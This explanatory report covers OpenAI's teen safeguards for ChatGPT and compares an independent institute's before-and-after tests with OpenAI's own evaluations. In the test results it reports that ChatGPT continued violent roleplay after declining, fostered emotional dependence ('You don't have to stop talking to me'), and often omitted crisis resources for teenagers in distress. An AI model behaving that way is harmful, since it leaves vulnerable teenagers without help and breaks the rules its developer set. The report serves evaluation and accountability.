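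Lueks and colleagues mention a less drastic option of using age inference to flag people who need a more precise check. OpenAI already does something like this when it moves an account to the teenage version and prompts the owner to verify their age. It could send the same prompt to a supposed 19-year-old who says she is in middle school, without waiting for months of activity.

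## What changes for under-18 users, and do the protections work?

Users whom OpenAI treats as under 18 get stricter content limits, study tools and reminders to take breaks. Parents can also receive alerts about serious risks, but only if their account is linked to their teenager's. In the most detailed independent test so far, ChatGPT reliably refused sexual roleplay but failed to refer teenagers in crisis to professional help about a quarter of the time. Alerts to parents rarely arrived in the same test.

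### From parental controls to ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, before age prediction was ready. A parent could link accounts with a teenager, block ChatGPT at set hours and turn off features such as voice and image generation. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), linking also reduced the teenager's exposure to graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. OpenAI called the controls the most effective way for parents to apply the teenage limits until age prediction arrived.

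In December OpenAI added the Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: put teenagers' safety first, encourage offline support, avoid both condescending to teenagers and treating them as adults, and set clear expectations. ChatGPT should take extra care with subjects such as suicide, dangerous substances and disordered eating, and with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. The principles describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but don't guarantee that the models will behave that way.

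In January 2026, OpenAI began using age prediction to automatically apply content limits to accounts it judged to be under 18, whether or not a parent had linked to them. By July, these limits covered self-harm and unhealthy body-image content as well as violence and roleplay, and teenagers who spent a long time in ChatGPT got more frequent break reminders (OpenAI, *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026).

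In August, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra features and safeguards within ordinary ChatGPT, with no separate app or model. OpenAI added homework reminders that steer pupils towards Study mode, which offers hints and questions instead of finished answers. It also tightened the Under-18 Principles, under which ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

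Every teenager's account gets the content limits, break reminders and study tools, according to OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT for Teens. Teenagers also see no adverts for now, according to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, which compares the adult and teenage versions.

### What needs a linked account

A linked parent can set Quiet Hours, when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and Study Hours, when new chats start in Study mode. The parent cannot read any conversations.

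Parents also need linked accounts to receive alerts. According to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, from late November 2026, trained reviewers look at conversations that suggest self-harm or disordered eating, and OpenAI alerts the parent if they find a serious concern. OpenAI also tells the parent if it permanently closes the teenager's account over conversations about violence. An alert gives the type of concern but doesn't include a transcript.

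This is much narrower than Altman's promise to try to contact the parents of any suicidal user under 18, and the authorities if necessary. OpenAI alerts only parents with linked accounts. The teenager has to agree to the link and can end it at any time, although OpenAI then tells the parent. A teenager who is hiding suicidal thoughts from their parents may be especially unlikely to agree.

Perhaps few families have linked accounts. Torney and Radesky argue that most families have benefited little from parental controls on social media because they find the controls confusing or never turn them on. Torney and Radesky also asked OpenAI how many parents and teenagers had signed up.

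OpenAI's promise about contacting the authorities is harder to check. When it launched parental controls, OpenAI was still working out when to contact emergency services. On its November help page, it tells parents to call emergency services if someone is in immediate danger, but it doesn't describe calling them itself. It may have a procedure that it doesn't explain there.

### The before-and-after test

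The Youth AI Safety Institute had been testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts when OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, so it repeated the tests afterwards. The first round ran from 13 July to 17 August 2026 and the second from 25 August to 28 September. The two rounds used more than 4,000 prompts, split about evenly.

ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual roleplay prompt in the test set, before and after the launch. It also generally declined to give instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. It was less consistent with violent roleplay, which it sometimes continued straight after declining. The Under-18 Principles rule out first-person violent roleplay even when it is not graphic.

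For the crisis test, the Institute wrote 390 mental health prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific medical or mental health professional, or a general medical resource. Testers sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and recorded what each reply contained. The Youth AI Safety Institute reported these results for the 201 prompts:

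| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Offered any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Urged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The fall in replies that included a hotline is about 20 prompts, which is harder to attribute to chance. But a hotline was only one of the resources the psychiatrists would accept, so a reply that sent a teenager to a doctor instead did not necessarily fail.

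More seriously, ChatGPT offered no resource for about a quarter of the prompts in each round. The Institute wanted at least 95% on the most severe harms. After the launch, ChatGPT fell short of that on suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating.

The results also varied widely by condition, which the averages don't show. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. For suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%, though the share offering any resource stayed at 88%. ChatGPT also gave unneeded crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD. The Institute worries that teenagers who see too many referrals will stop reading them.

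The Institute's clinicians judged much of the advice in the later replies sound, and some of it better than before. The later replies were about half as long, which should help a distressed reader, but they were harder to read, rising from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade reading level on matched prompts. Before the launch, almost every reply to the 201 prompts included a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but afterwards 13% did.

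OpenAI disputes the Institute's findings on referrals. It told Axios that its own, larger data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18 users over the same period, according to Fried's *Not safe for kids* (2026). Both findings could be true, because ChatGPT might have displayed more hotlines if more teenagers raised a crisis, or if it showed them to teenagers who didn't need them. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish how often ChatGPT offers help when a teenager needs it.

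### Did the launch cause the decline?

The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, which would make it impossible to isolate the effect of ChatGPT for Teens.

On 6 August, near the end of the first round, OpenAI began replacing GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that update, reports two results similar to the Institute's. On a set of health questions, Sol's answers were about a fifth shorter than those of GPT-5.5 Instant. Sol also did significantly worse than its predecessor in long simulated conversations about self-harm, where 90% of its replies were acceptable, compared with 97% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI added that it had not seen an increase in undesirable replies about self-harm in online experiments with the new model.

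The model update could explain at least part of the decline, so the Institute's claim that some protections "got worse with the new Teen mode" is stronger than its study design can support.

The test has other limits. The Institute did not test voice mode or calculate how often its scorers agreed with one another. Scorer agreement matters little for whether a reply named a hotline, but more for judgements about tone.

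### Why parents received so few alerts

In a separate test of alerts, the Institute created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account and held conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour, but none of these accounts produced an alert.

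Older accounts produced a few alerts. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from one linked account, and 541 of them warranted a crisis resource. The parent's account received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, another account produced two alerts from 450 prompts, both within an hour of testing on the subject. The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious any one conversation is.

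OpenAI told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and that much of the testing might have finished before then, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). This delay would explain why older accounts produced alerts and most new ones didn't, without the Institute's theory about history.

But it doesn't explain every failure. According to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), Tom Siegel, who runs the Institute, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than the activation period and still produced no alerts. The Institute's test shows that alerts can fail even when a teenager is explicit and the accounts have been linked for long enough, but not how often this happens, because the Institute has not given the exact number.

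The delay is also a weakness because a parent who links accounts one evening out of fear for their child may get no alert that night. OpenAI now warns on its help pages that activation can take "up to a few hours", but it added this warning only after the Institute's test. The Institute says that in its tests of mental health apps built for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

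By late November OpenAI was also introducing alerts for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends an account because of a serious concern about violence. The company doesn't appear to have announced a fix for missed alerts about self-harm.

### Friendliness, breaks and homework

The rule against implying feelings seems to have had little effect on ChatGPT's replies. The Institute ran 168 prompts about relationships and development on accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most replies were functionally identical before and after the launch. ChatGPT still described things it liked. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

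Some of the Institute's examples are less worrying, such as the phrases "I understand" and "I'm glad you told me", which are hard to avoid in a kind reply to someone in distress. The stronger evidence is that ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when another person posed the risk, but rarely did so when the problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

Break reminders were scarce. Testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts.

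The homework reminder appeared in 91% of the runs in which a tester asked for a finished assignment with Study mode off. ChatGPT still completed the assignment in all 80 runs, compared with about 80% of runs before the launch. Teenagers can also leave Study mode during the hours a parent has set. OpenAI told Fried that this was intentional and that it had consulted education experts and teenagers before designing Study Hours to be flexible. That is reasonable for a study aid, but a parent could easily assume that teenagers can't turn Study mode off during Study Hours. Quiet Hours are supposed to be mandatory, but the Institute found that teenagers could get around those too.

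### OpenAI's under-18 evaluations

OpenAI published its first evaluations for under-18 users in the GPT-5.6 system card. The company tested the models on difficult cases drawn from real use, many of them adversarial. The maximum score is 1, and a higher score means the model followed the rules for teenagers more closely.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 |
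| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |

OpenAI found no statistically significant differences between the models, even on eating disorders, where the gap was large. This suggests the test sets were fairly small. OpenAI also warns that the scores do not measure how often failures happen in ordinary use, because it chose hard cases for the tests.

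OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities. OpenAI has kept an under-18 section in later cards, including *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on the same day as the Institute's report. Newer models may therefore handle crises better or worse than the ones the Institute tested.

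OpenAI's and the Institute's tests mostly measure different things, so a self-harm score of 0.987 doesn't necessarily contradict the Institute's verdict. OpenAI checks whether a reply breaks its rules, for example by encouraging disordered eating. The Institute also checks whether the reply sends the teenager to someone who can help. A reply can refuse a dangerous request, gently suggest talking to a parent and still leave out the hotline. The two sets of results broadly agree on whether ChatGPT itself gives teenagers harmful instructions.

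### Teenagers' data and advertising

OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' conversations by default, as it does with adults', but the teenager or a linked parent can opt out. According to the Institute, asking OpenAI to delete data only keeps it out of future training. Saved memories are also on by default in most places. The Health feature is on by default for eligible teenagers in the US, but they have to choose to connect their Apple Health data and medical records.

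When the Institute created teenage accounts, it found personalised ads, personalised marketing and marketing measurement switched on. It saw no adverts when it tested free accounts registered to 13-year-olds, which fits OpenAI's statement that it does not "currently" show ads to teenagers, but it often saw product recommendations with prices and links. The ad setting may have little effect for now, but the Institute found no ban on showing ads to teenagers in OpenAI's legal documents.

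According to the Institute, a new California law will require OpenAI to turn off these advertising and marketing settings for teenagers in the state, who should not be able to turn them back on by themselves. The Institute does not name the law or say when it takes effect.

### Should teenagers be allowed to use ChatGPT?

OpenAI argues that keeping teenagers away from AI until adulthood would be like telling an earlier generation to avoid the internet until 18. It says nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. That suggests most of them do something useful with it, but the figure doesn't measure how much they learn or what else they use it for. OpenAI also reports "promising gains" in student performance from early evaluations of tools like Study mode. Those gains may not carry over to students who have ChatGPT do their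 assignments.

The Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. It wants OpenAI to stop marketing ChatGPT for Teens and to keep minors off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who was not involved in the test, told NPR that "AI is not ready for children yet". The Institute does not oppose teenage access in principle, and when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, Torney and Radesky called separate, age-appropriate versions the right direction.

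A ban would also depend on OpenAI's ability to identify minors. If OpenAI removed only minors who gave their real age, some would return with an adult birth date and lose the protections that do work. OpenAI never moved the Institute's own adult-registered accounts to the teenage version. The company told Fried that age prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users get some weaker protections in the meantime. The Institute's proposal to restrict everyone who hasn't verified their age would cover minors OpenAI hasn't identified, but it would heavily burden adults.

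The Institute also did not test what teenagers would do without ChatGPT. Some might talk to a parent or counsellor, and others might turn to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. Its results support a ban less than they support specific fixes, such as naming a hotline whenever a teenager appears suicidal and putting the time of the conversation on each alert. OpenAI could make both changes without removing anyone. The case for pausing the marketing is also stronger than the case for a ban, because parents who trust the alerts may watch their children less closely.
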